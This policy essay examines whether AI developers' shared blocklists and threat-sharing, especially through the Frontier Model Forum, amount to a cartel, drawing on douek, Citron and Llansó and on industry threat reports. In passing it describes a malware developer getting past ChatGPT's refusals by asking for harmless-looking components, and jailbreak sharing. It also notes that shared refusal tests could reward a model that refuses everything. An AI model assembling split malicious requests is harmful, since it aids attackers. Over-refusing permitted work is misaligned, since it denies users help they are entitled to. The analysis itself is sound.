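# Shared blocklists and threat-sharing among AI developers: when joint safety work becomes a cartel

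## Background: how AI developers exclude users, and why they compare notes

Companies that offer AI models to the public also decide who may use them and for what. They keep blocklists, which are lists of people, accounts, organisations or items that a service refuses to serve or carry. Because a person whom one company turns away can try the next, the companies have begun to share what they know. Threat-sharing is the exchange of technical traces, methods and findings about misuse between organisations, whether or not they jointly decide to exclude anyone. Supporters regard it as ordinary security work, but critics think it could become a cartel, because the companies exchanging the information are each other's main competitors and a person whom all of them refuse loses most of the market at once.

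### How a developer turns someone away

The mildest form of exclusion applies to a single request. Developers train their models to decline certain tasks, and they run separate programs, called classifiers, that scan traffic for signs of misuse. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives stealing login credentials as an example of a task that OpenAI trains its models to refuse. It also acknowledges that a request to find vulnerabilities in code may come from a programmer who wants to fix them or from someone who wants to exploit them.

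A patient user can work around a refusal because it leaves the account open. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), one of the company's regular threat reports, describes a Russian-speaking malware developer whose direct requests ChatGPT refused. The developer then asked for components that were not malicious in themselves, such as code that reads the passwords stored in a browser, and probably put them together elsewhere. OpenAI places such requests in a "gray zone" and handles them by looking at a user's behaviour over time. This means judging the user rather than a single request, which makes a mistake more serious.

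A developer can also limit a capability to customers it has vetted. OpenAI started doing this for computer security in February 2026. In April it added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a more permissive model for defensive work, with plans to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the change as a shift from restricting what models do to verifying who gets access. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026) reported that OpenAI reserved the full cyber abilities of its Astra model for a limited group of testers while it prepared a broad release. The programme is now called Daybreak Access. An individual's eligibility depends, among other things, on identity verification and hardware security keys, according to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting*.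 This arrangement doesn't need a blocklist, because nobody can use the restricted capability until OpenAI admits them.

Banning removes the account altogether. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes the company's usual process. Staff detect suspicious activity, investigate what the user was doing, identify who is behind it where the evidence allows, and ban the accounts. They then use the findings to improve safeguards and, "when relevant", share them with governments, partners and the public.

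Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That total covers far more than hackers and spies, because the grounds for a ban in Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* include repeated breaches of its usage policy, other breaches of its terms, and opening an account from a country it does not serve. By comparison, when Anthropic studied the techniques of cyberattackers it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026, it had enough detail to assess 832 accounts thoroughly. Anthropic also sometimes puts a whole organisation on hold for unusual activity, and members whose own accounts are in good standing then have to request a review.

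Some of these decisions are false positives, in which an innocent person or harmless item is flagged as a threat. In the same six months, Anthropic received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, a little over one for every ten appeals. This ratio is not the error rate for all bans, because there were about 29 bans for every appeal, and the users who didn't appeal include both those who knew they had broken the rules and those who went elsewhere. If most of the reversals corrected real errors, false positives are not rare at this scale.

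Finally, a developer can shut out a whole country or a class of companies. OpenAI publishes a list of the countries it supports, and anyone who uses its services from elsewhere risks a block. Location is a crude test. OpenAI acknowledges in *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* that users in supported countries sometimes see the error message meant for unsupported ones. The test may also miss people it is meant to block. OpenAI blocks access from North Korea, but in 2025 it banned a cluster of Korean-language accounts whose behaviour fitted what security researchers know of North Korean hackers. It could not confirm who they were.

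Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused to serve any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions such as China. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) cites security, because Chinese law can compel a company to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It also gives a reason that is at least partly commercial, that such companies could use Anthropic's models to advance their own through distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) and "compete globally" with American and allied firms. Both reasons appear in the same paragraph, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much weight each one carried.

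### Why one developer acting alone achieves little

A user banned by one AI developer can still register with a rival. In the best documented case, OpenAI disrupted an influence operation, a covert campaign to sway public opinion, in 2024 and named it "A2Z". In 2025 Anthropic disrupted and exposed another operation, which OpenAI connected with the same actor. OpenAI did not claim that its ban had caused the actor to move to Anthropic's models, and the actor may well have been using both companies' models all along. Either way, the actor kept operating after OpenAI's ban.

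Other users spread their work across several models from the start. OpenAI's 2025 report describes a Russian operation that had ChatGPT write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video generators. It also describes a group of Chinese-language accounts that asked ChatGPT how to automate more of their phishing with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. Each developer sees only the part of the work done on its own model. One company may see what looks like translation practice, while another has seen fake accounts posting the same text.

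Information from outside fills some of the gap. OpenAI made the A2Z connection because Anthropic had published its own findings in detail. *AI Integrity* (2026), a paper on protecting AI models from hidden tampering, recommends that the US Department of Homeland Security set up a centre where developers, data-centre operators and government agencies would exchange threat intelligence, so that each company could see attack patterns that others had observed.

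Threat-sharing can help developers keep a user banned from one hosted service from moving to another, but it can't keep that user from downloading a model and running it without an account. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against the Japanese prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The same user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT and that the wider effort relied in part on AI models running on the operators' own machines.

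### What the companies exchange, and through whom

Much of the information that developers share consists of indicators, which are technical traces, such as an account detail, network address or pattern of behaviour, that point to a threat. In one of OpenAI's 2025 cases, other investigators reported that the email address behind a ChatGPT account had also been used to send phishing messages. A second company that finds the address among its own customers has reason to look more closely, but does not yet have proof, since criminals steal addresses and many people can share one network connection.

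A hash is a short digital fingerprint computed from a file, which can be used to recognise copies without sharing the file itself. Some hashes match only exact copies, while others also match near-copies, such as a resized picture. AI developers already use hashes to detect images of child sexual abuse. Of the 15,079 reports that Anthropic sent to the American clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from hash matches. *BinaryShield* (2025) proposes a similar method for text. A service that detects a malicious prompt would share a fingerprint of it with other services, which could then recognise similar prompts without reading the original.

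Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share information on AI threats through the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry non-profit. It launched in July 2023 with a mandate to build secure channels for this. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* made public that, by March 2025, all its members had signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement.

The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), an older social media body, runs a database of hashes of terrorist and violent extremist content for its member platforms. Each member decides for itself what to do when a file matches.

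### Cartels and boycotts in plain words

A cartel is a group of competing firms that agree to act together on something they would otherwise compete over, such as price. If every baker in a town agrees to charge the same, customers can't find cheaper bread by going to another baker. The legal scholar evelyn douek applied the word to speech, using "content cartel" for platforms that jointly decide what may be said online without being accountable for it.

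A group boycott is an agreement among competitors not to deal with a particular person or firm. Suppose all the flour merchants in a region agree to stop supplying a baker who sells too cheaply, so the baker can't switch to another merchant. If each merchant instead stopped on its own because the baker didn't pay, the baker would be just as short of flour, but it wouldn't be a group boycott because there was no agreement. AI companies with the same policy may likewise have agreed on it, or each may have chosen it separately because they faced the same risks and the same government. For example, RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, noted in its report on Anthropic's ownership rule that OpenAI's products are also unavailable in China.

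### Four degrees of joint action

"Sharing" covers arrangements that differ a good deal in how much they leave to the individual company. It helps to separate four degrees.

1. Sharing methods of attack: one developer shows the others a new jailbreak, a way of wording a request that gets past a model's safeguards.
2. Sharing identifiers of suspects: one developer sends the others the email addresses behind accounts it has banned for fraud.
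3. Sharing a common rule on what to refuse: the developers settle together which questions about dangerous viruses their models should decline.
4. Agreeing to exclude: the developers promise each other that anyone whom one of them bans, all of them will ban.

The cartel charge grows stronger with each degree. Companies can share a description of a jailbreak without naming anybody. Sharing an email address singles out a person, but the company that receives it can still investigate and decide for itself. A common rule takes away part of that freedom, since a user refused by one company will be refused by the next. An agreement to exclude takes away the rest and fits the definition of a group boycott.

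The evidence that AI developers do these things becomes scarcer in the same order. Sharing of methods is well documented. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 confirmed that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) included detailed case studies intended to help other developers recognise the same patterns. However, sharing methods can also reveal identifiers. Anthropic's case studies include the online aliases of some suspects and a web domain that one of them registered.

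AI developers also share identifiers of suspects. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes how the company followed a lead from WhatsApp to a network of scammers in Cambodia. OpenAI banned the accounts and passed indicators to "industry partners and relevant authorities". It did not name the partners, so it is unclear whether they included rival AI developers. OpenAI also found signs that some of the scammers were trafficking victims whom the gangs had forced to work, so a correct indicator can still point to someone who deserves help.

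The nearest documented case to a common rule on refusals is the FMF's work on dual-use prompts, which are requests that could serve a harmless or harmful purpose. The FMF has used its agreement to develop practice documents on how models should respond to such prompts in biology and computer security, along with test datasets. It describes these as resources, and nothing it has announced obliges members to follow them.

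The Frontier Model Forum's own account so far contains no agreement to exclude users, although critics fear one. Its May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists the purposes for which members may use the information they receive, and joint bans are not among them. The list does allow members to build profiles of threat actors and improve their own detection systems, so a company may well ban someone after a tip from a competitor. Whether the ban is still a separate decision depends on how much checking the company does before it acts.

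## The "content cartel" argument and what would have to be true for it to hold

The "content cartel" charge comes from evelyn douek's *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020), a paper about social media platforms. The charge applies to the joint removal of people as well as content, but only when it happens "without adequate oversight". She does not object to joint action as such and thinks some of it is necessary. She also points out that members of ordinary cartels hide what they are doing, while platforms advertise their cooperation and governments ask them for more of it.

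### Why competition does not settle the matter

Competition among platforms would, in douek's view, reduce the danger of a single company setting the limits of debate, but it would leave other problems unsolved and make some of them worse. It gives people whom a platform has wrongly removed somewhere else to go, but terrorists can use the same alternatives. When the messaging service Telegram removed some accounts belonging to the Islamic State (ISIS), their users moved to a service called Riot. When Riot removed them too, they moved to TamTam, which was smaller than Telegram and less able to respond.

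Small firms are a second difficulty. YouTube spent more than $100 million on technology to identify copyright violations, which no start-up could afford. If governments hold every platform to the standard that the largest can meet, strict rules protect the largest from new rivals. Shared tools can help small firms meet that standard. A Polish man in his twenties was running the website JustPaste.it by himself when ISIS supporters began using it for propaganda. He had trouble moderating material in Arabic, and one option was to remove all of it. Joining GIFCT gave him a less drastic method. In this case cooperation probably saved some lawful speech, a benefit that critics of shared databases seldom mention.

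Platforms also have the same reason as AI developers to share information, since some campaigns run across many services. In 2019, investigators found a suspected Russian intelligence operation on more than 30 platforms and in nine languages.

These are good reasons for cooperation, and douek accepts them. But cooperation works because a decision made in one place takes effect in many, and this also removes the protection that competition would have given someone harmed by a bad decision.

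### How the scope grows

"Content cartel creep" is douek's term for the spread of joint action from one subject to the next. It began with images of child sexual abuse. In 2009 Microsoft and the researcher Hany Farid developed PhotoDNA, which turns such images into hashes. Non-profit organisations keep databases of these hashes, and companies check uploads against them. Hardly anyone thinks the companies should compete over this. Even so, the operator of the British database made a bad error in 2008 when it listed the cover of an album by the rock band Scorpions. Internet providers blocked the band's Wikipedia page, and most British users could no longer edit any page on Wikipedia.

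The next proposal was a shared database of terrorist content. Technology executives at first rejected it in 2016, because nobody agrees on what counts as terrorist speech. One of them predicted that governments "would all come knocking". By the end of that year Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube had announced the database anyway. By 2020 politicians and researchers were proposing similar arrangements for foreign influence campaigns, deepfakes and hate speech, often citing the earlier databases as precedents. In douek's account, people object to an arrangement, then accept it because the threat is serious and the category narrow, and later widen the category.

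Her account builds on Danielle Citron's *Extremist Speech, Compelled Conformity, and Censorship Creep* (2018), which defined censorship creep as the expansion of speech policies beyond their original goals. Citron gave three causes. First, vague terms such as "terrorist content" can stretch to cover news reports and political dissent. Second, companies apply their terms of service worldwide, so material that a French court could block only in France disappears everywhere once a company decides it breaks the rules. Third, the process is opaque, because an official who reports a post through a company's ordinary complaints form leaves none of the public traces that a court order would.

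Citron saw government pressure behind all three. European officials had threatened new laws after the terrorist attacks of 2015, and the four companies announced their database one day before the European Commission published a critical review of how they handled hate speech. The timing supports her reading but does not prove it. If she is right, the cartel comparison is a little misleading, since the companies were giving in to governments more than pursuing a joint interest of their own.

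Two of Citron's examples bear on threat-sharing. American fusion centres, where federal, state and local agencies pool intelligence, began as a counter-terrorism measure and came to cover all crimes, threats and hazards. They exchange information about people, as AI developers do, and show that creep isn't limited to lists of forbidden videos. But the American database of child abuse images had not, when she wrote, become a tool for censoring anything else. Citron attributed this to a category that is easy to define and an expert organisation in charge of the list. One example is weak evidence, but it suggests that creep is avoidable.

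Emma Llansó, then at the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group, had warned about the terrorism database the day after the companies announced it. In CDT's *Takedown Collaboration by Private Companies Creates Troubling Precedent* (2016), she acknowledged the companies' promise that each would review its own matches, but doubted it would make much difference. She argued that once a leading company had listed a video as among the worst it had seen, any other company that kept the video would have to explain why, and that small companies without reviewers would block whatever matched. She saw only a "razor thin" chance that the database would not become a list of material that every member bans.

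That was a prediction, made before the database was running. Just Security's later *GIFCT Possibly the Most Important Acronym You've Never Heard Of* fits the part about small firms. It describes them as unable to monitor everything on their services, which makes it much easier to connect to the database and remove what others have flagged. In Reason (2021), Llansó added that the risk of mistaken takedowns rises as the database expands.

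### Why a joint decision can be as unaccountable as a monopolist's

When several companies act on shared information, a person who loses an account or a post may not know which company made the original judgment, as they would with a monopolist. In 2020 only GIFCT's members knew what was in its database or who had put it there. An appeal to the platform that removed a post might therefore never reach the platform that made the mistake.

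The closest parallel in douek's paper to what AI developers now do comes from the 2019 Hong Kong protests, when companies exchanged leads about suspicious accounts. Twitter, Facebook and Google removed accounts linked to a Chinese influence campaign at roughly the same time. Facebook had started its investigation after a tip from Twitter, and Google said only that its removals were consistent with what the other two had announced. Twitter's removals turned out to include a number of innocent users. Only Twitter released its data, and it took most of the criticism for errors that the others may have made as well, which gives companies a reason to publish less.

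The same events illustrate what douek calls a "false patina of legitimacy". If three companies ban the same account, one may have investigated and the other two trusted its finding, but outsiders will naturally assume that all three investigated and reached the same result.

Her other two objections concern uniformity. Large companies build the tools and fill the databases, so their view of a contested category becomes the rule for small companies that had no part in it. And when every platform draws the line in the same place, it looks as if society had agreed on it. douek's example is Alex Jones, the American conspiracy theorist. After Apple removed his material from iTunes, other platforms quickly followed, and Mark Zuckerberg decided at three in the morning to remove him from Facebook after hearing of Apple's move. Platforms can act alike without any agreement, so her argument covers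 more than the law on boycotts does.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also wrote of the "GIFCT content cartel". It objected that industry still controlled the operating board even after GIFCT added an advisory committee. The legal scholar Daphne Keller, quoted in Stanford CIS's *The Future of Free Speech Online May Depend on This Database*, complained that four platforms had built an opaque and powerful system "applying rules that aren't the law".

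Keller's complaint is much weaker where the rules being enforced are laws. Images of child sexual abuse have no lawful use that a platform might wrongly suppress, and douek treats them as an easy case for cooperation, provided that someone oversees it. She thinks each platform should decide alone how to handle lawful but disputed material, such as the posts of people like Jones, and give its reasons in public. For material between these extremes, she wants evidence on how common it is, how accurate the technology is, what it would cost a small platform to build its own, how much harm is at stake, and how far people disagree about the definition. She did not think the companies had released enough information for anyone to assess this.

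In her view, making cooperation acceptable depends mostly on institutions. Independent experts need the power to demand information. Published figures should reward accuracy, but GIFCT's first transparency report featured the number of hashes added, which members can raise by adding bad ones. Smaller members should have a say in the rules. Companies that remove content centrally should also correct mistakes centrally, so that someone who wins an appeal on one platform doesn't have to repeat it on the others. Some of this has since happened. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Hash Databases, Due Diligence, and the Boundaries of Government Oversight*, GIFCT and a similar body, the Tech Coalition, have carried out human rights assessments, set up advisory groups and committed themselves to regular reporting. Criticism from 2020 shouldn't be read as a description of GIFCT today, although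 assessments and reports don't by themselves show that wrongly listed items get removed.

### Nowhere else to go: who makes the claim

The strongest form of the argument is that if every major provider removes someone at once, that person has nowhere else to go, so an error that would be a nuisance coming from one company shuts them out completely. Douek makes a more limited claim, that if one platform wrongly classifies an image as terrorist content, all the participating platforms become much more likely to remove it.

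Citron had already made a stronger version of the claim in her article. She wrote that if the major platforms treated a hash as an automatic reason to block content, it "would effectively not exist", and nobody could route around the censorship. She was answering an old saying that the internet treats censorship as damage and routes around it. The saying was reasonable in the early 1990s, when material blocked on one site could reappear on another and reach about as many readers, but much less so once a few platforms held most of the audience. Her claim is conditional, however, and it is about content rather than people, since a person whose video is in the database can still post other videos.

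James Grimmelmann extended the "content cartel" argument to the speaker who runs out of alternatives. In his 2021 review of douek's paper for Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, he wrote that content cartels remove a classic safety valve, the "alternative avenues for the speaker's messages". He offered this as an explanation of her point about the power of the powerful, but she discusses that point in terms of large platforms setting standards for small ones.

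Supporters of sharing reply that exclusion is the purpose. Ro Khanna, a member of the US Congress, proposed a consortium of platforms so that a bad actor could not be "kicked off Facebook and just go open an account on Twitter". Grimmelmann likewise argues in the same review that bans on truly bad actors have to hold everywhere, or those people will move to the most permissive platform. Even douek seems to have been undecided. Her slides for a 2021 talk, *The Most Important Database You've Never Heard Of*, list the worldwide effect of takedowns under companies' own rules as both a benefit, with a question mark, and a concern, with an exclamation mark.

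The two sides largely agree about what a shared ban does to the person banned. They disagree about how often that person will be innocent and what happens when they are. Neither an argument about cartels nor one about security can settle this unless it covers error rates and appeals.

### From losing an audience to losing a tool

Everything so far concerns speech platforms, but AI developers share information about threats too. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies use the Frontier Model Forum to help each other detect adversarial distillation, which is distillation that breaches their terms of service. Applying douek's paper to this threat-sharing is an inference, because the paper is not about AI developers.

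The nearest published argument seems to be Madhavi Singh's 2026 article for the competition policy site ProMarket. It is about Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave more than 40 companies exclusive access to its Claude Mythos model to find and fix security flaws. Singh warns that the project could become "a front for an illegal cartel". Her concern is who gets let in, and nobody in Glasswing had agreed to ban a user. Her article therefore supports the general suspicion of joint security work among large companies, but it doesn't show that shared bans exist or do harm.

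The effects of exclusion change when the thing withheld is a tool. A speaker removed from a platform loses an audience but can still write and film, while a programmer refused by AI developers may work more slowly at everything, including tasks unrelated to the original suspicion. Singh observes that Glasswing included the large firm CrowdStrike but left out smaller security firms, and that Google could secure its products before some of its competitors could. A business that loses this kind of access can fall behind its rivals.

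A banned AI user is better off than a banned social media user in another respect. People value a social network for the other people on it, so an equally well-built site with no users is a poor substitute. A model works as well for one customer as for a million. Someone banned by the main AI developers needs only one adequate provider outside the arrangement, or a model to download, whereas a banned social media user also needs their audience to move. Much of the exclusion claim depends on how good the remaining options are, which will vary from user to user.

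Unfortunately, attackers benefit in the same way. Propaganda does most of its harm where many people see it, so keeping it off the largest platforms prevents much of that harm, but malware is just as dangerous when an obscure AI provider helped write it. The case for including nearly every provider is therefore stronger for AI than for speech, and if nearly all of them joined, a mistaken ban would be harder to escape.

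The reply that some material is illegal everywhere applies only partly to AI developers. An image of child abuse is itself illegal, and a hash match identifies it. Stealing passwords is also a crime, but an indicator does not prove that someone has done it. Part of douek's argument is also weaker here. She values disagreement among platforms because the limits of debate should stay open to challenge, but companies don't need different policies on credential theft. That part of her argument becomes relevant again once developers align on which questions about biology or politics their models should refuse.

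Defenders of cooperation say AI developers do too little of it. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that the signs of distillation are scattered across many firms, so only a joint effort can stop it. Its authors helped develop the bill they recommend, which is a reason for some caution. But they cite testimony from Chris Meserole, the Frontier Model Forum's executive director, that worries about antitrust law had kept members from even discussing how to counter distillation. If that is accurate, the developers were not acting like a cartel on distillation when he testified.

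### Five questions for any arrangement

The cartel charge combines two complaints, that people are shut out and that nobody is accountable for it. One can hold without the other. A secret list shared by two small companies is unaccountable but excludes hardly anyone, while the child abuse databases exclude material very widely and most people accept them. The first two questions below test for exclusion, and the other three test for accountability.

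1. How much of the market takes part? Citron's argument needed the dominant platforms to act together. The Frontier Model Forum's members do not include SpaceXAI, as Just Security's authors note, or any start-up or smaller company. Counting members is only a beginning, though, since what matters to a banned user is whether someone outside offers an adequate substitute for the particular work. A narrow membership also has a cost, because the small firms left out get no warning about the attackers who come to them next.

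2. Does each member decide for itself? A written promise of independent review is weak evidence, for the reasons Llansó gave. It would be more telling to know how often a member looks into a tip and declines to act on it. If that never happens, either the tips are excellent or nobody is checking them, and an outsider would have to re-examine a sample to find out which.

3. How far can the scope grow? The child abuse databases have a category that is easy to state and a keeper outside the companies. An arrangement against "misuse" or "threats" has neither unless its founders supply them. It helps to ask who can add a category, whether they must announce it, and whether the new category would have justified setting up the arrangement in the first place.

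4. Can outsiders see the list? Publishing it in full would warn attackers, and douek concedes that transparency can help people evade the rules. With a list of suspects there is the further problem that publication would itself harm anyone listed by mistake. A reasonable minimum is that an independent auditor can inspect all of it and that people can find out whether a shared entry contributed to their own ban. If the companies alone can see the list, nobody else can check their answers to the other four questions.

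5. Can an error be corrected everywhere it has gone? Llansó asked in 2016 whether a user would know that hash-sharing had caused a removal, whether she could appeal to the central database, and whether a company that discovered its own mistake could tell the others to look again. For a banned AI user the last of these is probably the most important. The company that made the mistake may restore the account within a week, but the user remains shut out elsewhere if the other companies received the accusation and never received the retraction.

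## Establishing what AI developers share

Those questions are hard to answer for the largest AI developers because they have not published the agreement under which they share information. Most of what outsiders know comes from the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), which announced the agreement on 28 March 2025 and has since described it in a progress update, an issue brief and testimony to Congress. Because the FMF runs the exchange, its accounts are good evidence of the rules but much weaker evidence of how closely members follow them.

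### The agreement and its three categories

All six members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) signed. The FMF said in its announcement that the companies' experts and lawyers had spent the previous year working out what they could exchange and what legal protection they needed. Meanwhile, it tested briefings on material members had already published, including jailbreaks from Anthropic and threat reports from OpenAI.

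*Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), given to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, describes the result as a "voluntary information sharing side agreement". "Voluntary" presumably means that a company that catches a dangerous user has no duty to warn its competitors, which would limit both the agreement's power to shut anyone out and its value as a warning system.

Whatever members share has to fall into one of three categories.

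- Vulnerabilities are flaws that undermine a model's safety or security. The FMF's examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, which means tampering with the data a model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to frontier models or to manipulate them. The examples are attack vectors (the routes an attacker takes), cyber-threat indicators and "potential threat actors".
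- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to develop biological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Exchanging vulnerabilities is a clear case of sharing methods, the mildest of the four degrees of joint action. Capabilities of concern are facts about the companies' own models and don't involve users, but companies that agree on which abilities are dangerous have taken a step towards a common rule on what to refuse. The threats category covers two degrees, because an attack vector is a method, while an indicator or a "potential threat actor" can identify a suspect. The word "potential" suggests that a member may pass on a suspicion before confirming it.

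The FMF's definition of a threat is narrower than the everyday meaning. It seems to cover someone who manipulates a model into writing malware by disguising the request, but not a fraudster who asks for help with love letters, because the fraudster misuses the model without attacking it. On this reading, most of the people that developers ban have done nothing the threats category covers.

The Frontier Model Forum included "threat actors" among the examples in its issue brief of 12 May 2026, but left them out of its slides for a workshop two days later at NIST, the US standards agency. The slides also shorten the examples in the other categories, so the omission was probably to save space and not a change of policy.

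The three categories hardly changed between March 2025 and May 2026. That is some reassurance against scope creep, but stable wording doesn't guarantee a stable scope. OpenAI has confirmed that it also shares information about adversarial distillation through the FMF, according to Roya News' *Rare alliance between major U.S. artificial intelligence companies*, although none of the categories mentions distillation by name.

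### What a member may do with the information

The agreement also restricts what recipients can do with the information they receive. The Frontier Model Forum's issue brief of May 2026 lists nine permitted uses. These can be matched with the four degrees of joint action, though the Forum did not rank them that way.

| Permitted use | What it allows | Nearest degree of joint action |
|---|---|---|
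| Threat detection and security | Better detection and threat intelligence, including "threat actor profiling" | Sharing identifiers |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Spotting unusual behaviour, unauthorised access or possible misuse | Sharing methods or identifiers |
| Incident response | Preparing for particular threats in advance | Sharing methods |
| Safeguards | Defending models against known attacks | Sharing methods |
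| Vulnerability assessments | Finding and fixing weaknesses in a company's own systems | Sharing methods |
| Safety research | Research on responsible development and independent evaluation | Sharing methods |
| Model evaluations | Designing safety tests, including automated ones | Sharing methods, or a common rule if members adopt the same tests |
| Safe development of models | Training models to close known safety gaps | Sharing methods, or a common rule if members train towards the same answers |
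| Safety guidance development | Writing internal policies and compliance procedures | A common rule, if members adopt the same policies |

None of the nine is an agreement to exclude anyone. Most would be uncontroversial in any industry that has to defend itself against attackers.

"Threat actor profiling" is the use most clearly aimed at people. In security work, a profile collects what investigators know about an adversary so that they can recognise it next time. Anthropic published something close to one in September 2026, covering a group it labels GTG-20006 and connects with the Russian espionage group Midnight Blizzard. It describes the group's malware and phishing methods and more than 20 organisations the group targeted, and includes the online handle of one Russian-speaking operator.

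Most of that profile describes how the group works. Another developer could use it to recognise the group even after its members changed their email addresses. But a profile based on behaviour can also match a security researcher testing the same techniques for a client.

The FMF placed conditions on six of the nine uses. Profiling has to be "solely for safety and security purposes", and the other five carry similar restrictions. As written, these conditions bar a member from using a tip to keep out a customer who is building a competing product. They are harder to apply when a company sincerely regards a competitor as a security risk. The FMF has not explained who decides whether a use counts as safety and security, or what happens to a member that gets it wrong.

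The permitted uses also do not rule out banning an account after a tip. A member can add a shared indicator to its monitoring system and close any account the system flags, under the member's own terms of service and without having promised anyone to do so.

### What members report having exchanged

In February 2026, nearly a year after the announcement, the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had "successfully shared" information of the kinds the agreement covers. Its examples were collections of jailbreaks, security vulnerabilities and improved safety protocols. These all concern methods of attack or defence, so they belong to the mildest degree. The update mentioned potential threat actors only as something members may share.

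The update neither confirms nor rules out that members exchanged names. The most natural reading is that they mainly exchanged technical material, but the FMF's general statement covers all three categories, and an organisation describing confidential work would have good reason to choose examples that wouldn't embarrass anyone.

The FMF says the shared information helped its members make their models and systems safer, but it gave no figures and described no attack that a tip had stopped. The benefits are therefore about as hard to verify as the harms that critics fear. One detailed example, with anything useful to attackers removed, would make the case for sharing much stronger.

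The FMF also announced a pilot to share information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier AI developers. In May it was still working on the pilot and on possible sharing with governments. It has not said which information the pilot would include. If the new participants received identifiers as well as methods, a wrongly flagged person would have fewer AI developers to turn to. The FMF could avoid much of this problem by starting with jailbreaks and other methods.

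There has been little news since. In September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* listed two briefs from July, one on testing models in several languages and the other on AI agents that use biological tools. It listed no new update on information-sharing and no announcement of an outside participant. The Forum still had six members when Meserole testified in June.

### How refusals could become alike without a list of people

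The FMF's practice documents and test datasets for dual-use prompts raise a separate concern. Suppose a user asks how a particular change would affect a virus's ability to infect human cells. A vaccine researcher or someone planning an attack might need the answer. If one developer's model answers and another's refuses, both of them can switch to the one that answers. Developers therefore have a good reason to discuss which prompts their models should refuse.

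A shared resource could make developers' models behave alike. The developers would collect borderline requests, describe what a good response looks like, and turn these into a test. Each company would run its model on the test and adjust its training where the result was poor. After a few rounds, the models would tend to refuse the same requests. The agreement permits every part of this process, since members may use shared information to design evaluations, train models and write internal policies.

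This can happen without anyone promising anything. A company may treat the test as advice and still train its models to score well, especially if a poor score would look bad after an accident. The result could resemble a common rule on refusals, even though every member remained formally free to decide.

A blocklist harms people whom somebody suspects, rightly or wrongly, but a common practice on refusals also reaches people whom no developer has ever suspected, because it applies to everyone who asks the question. It harms each of them less, since they keep their accounts and can use the model for other work. But an appeal won't help much, because there is no accusation to disprove. A refused researcher needs a way to challenge the rule itself or to prove that she has a legitimate reason for an exception. The vetted-access programmes that developers run for computer security are one model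 for such exceptions.

Cooperation might even reduce refusals. A company without much expertise in biology may refuse anything that mentions a dangerous virus, just as the operator of JustPaste.it considered removing everything in Arabic. Good guidance could show the company which questions are safe to answer. The FMF's datasets could help in this way if they penalise a model for refusing harmless requests as well as for answering dangerous ones. A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test that counts only dangerous answers.

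The FMF planned to share more about these resources later in 2026, but by September none had appeared under a recognisable title in its list of publications. Some of the work may never be published, because the FMF's priorities for the year included developing tools too sensitive to release publicly, and a collection of borderline questions about viruses could well be one of them. The FMF could still publish the principles for deciding what to refuse without publishing the questions.

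Outsiders could study the effect without the FMF's permission by putting the same borderline requests to models from FMF members and other companies, and repeating the test over time. If only members' refusals became more alike, likely causes would include the shared resources, government guidance and fear of lawsuits. Even a clear result would therefore not prove that members had agreed on anything. So far, the evidence shows that developers have built shared material on refusals, but not that their models have converged because of it.

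### Channels outside the agreement

Most documented cases of developers passing on identifiers come from their own threat reports. Besides the case of the Cambodian scammers, OpenAI shared "relevant indicators with industry partners" after disabling accounts that Russian speakers had used to develop malware. Anthropic reported doing the same, where appropriate, in the cases it described in September 2026.

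In these exchanges, the companies probably dealt with each other directly rather than through the FMF. OpenAI did not mention the FMF in its report, and romance and investment scams fit the FMF's categories poorly. However, WhatsApp, which supplied the lead on the Cambodian network, belongs to Meta, an FMF member.

If so, the exchanges with the best evidence that identifiers were shared took place outside the FMF agreement, which has published limits. Members can use information they receive under that agreement in only nine ways. No comparable list is public for tips that one company's investigators send directly to another's. The FMF's rules alone therefore reveal little about how widely an accusation could be shared.

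One of Anthropic's cases shows how an accurate indicator could point to the wrong party. Hackers whom Anthropic suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding ransom, stole a company's AI access keys, which let software use a model through the company's account. They then used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If a developer had shared the identity of the account behind the attacks, it would have named the company whose keys were stolen.

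Companies can also share a lot without identifying anyone. In its study of banned cyberattackers, Anthropic matched their behaviour to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques. It published some of the results in Verizon's annual report on data breaches, where defenders outside the FMF could read them. For many purposes, knowing an attacker's techniques is as useful as knowing a name, and the information stays useful for longer because attackers can change an email address more easily than their techniques.

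OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) allows the company to disclose personal data to "industry peers" if it decides, "in our sole discretion", that someone has broken its terms or the law. The policy requires any such disclosure to comply with the law. OpenAI also receives information from security and safety partners to prevent fraud and abuse.

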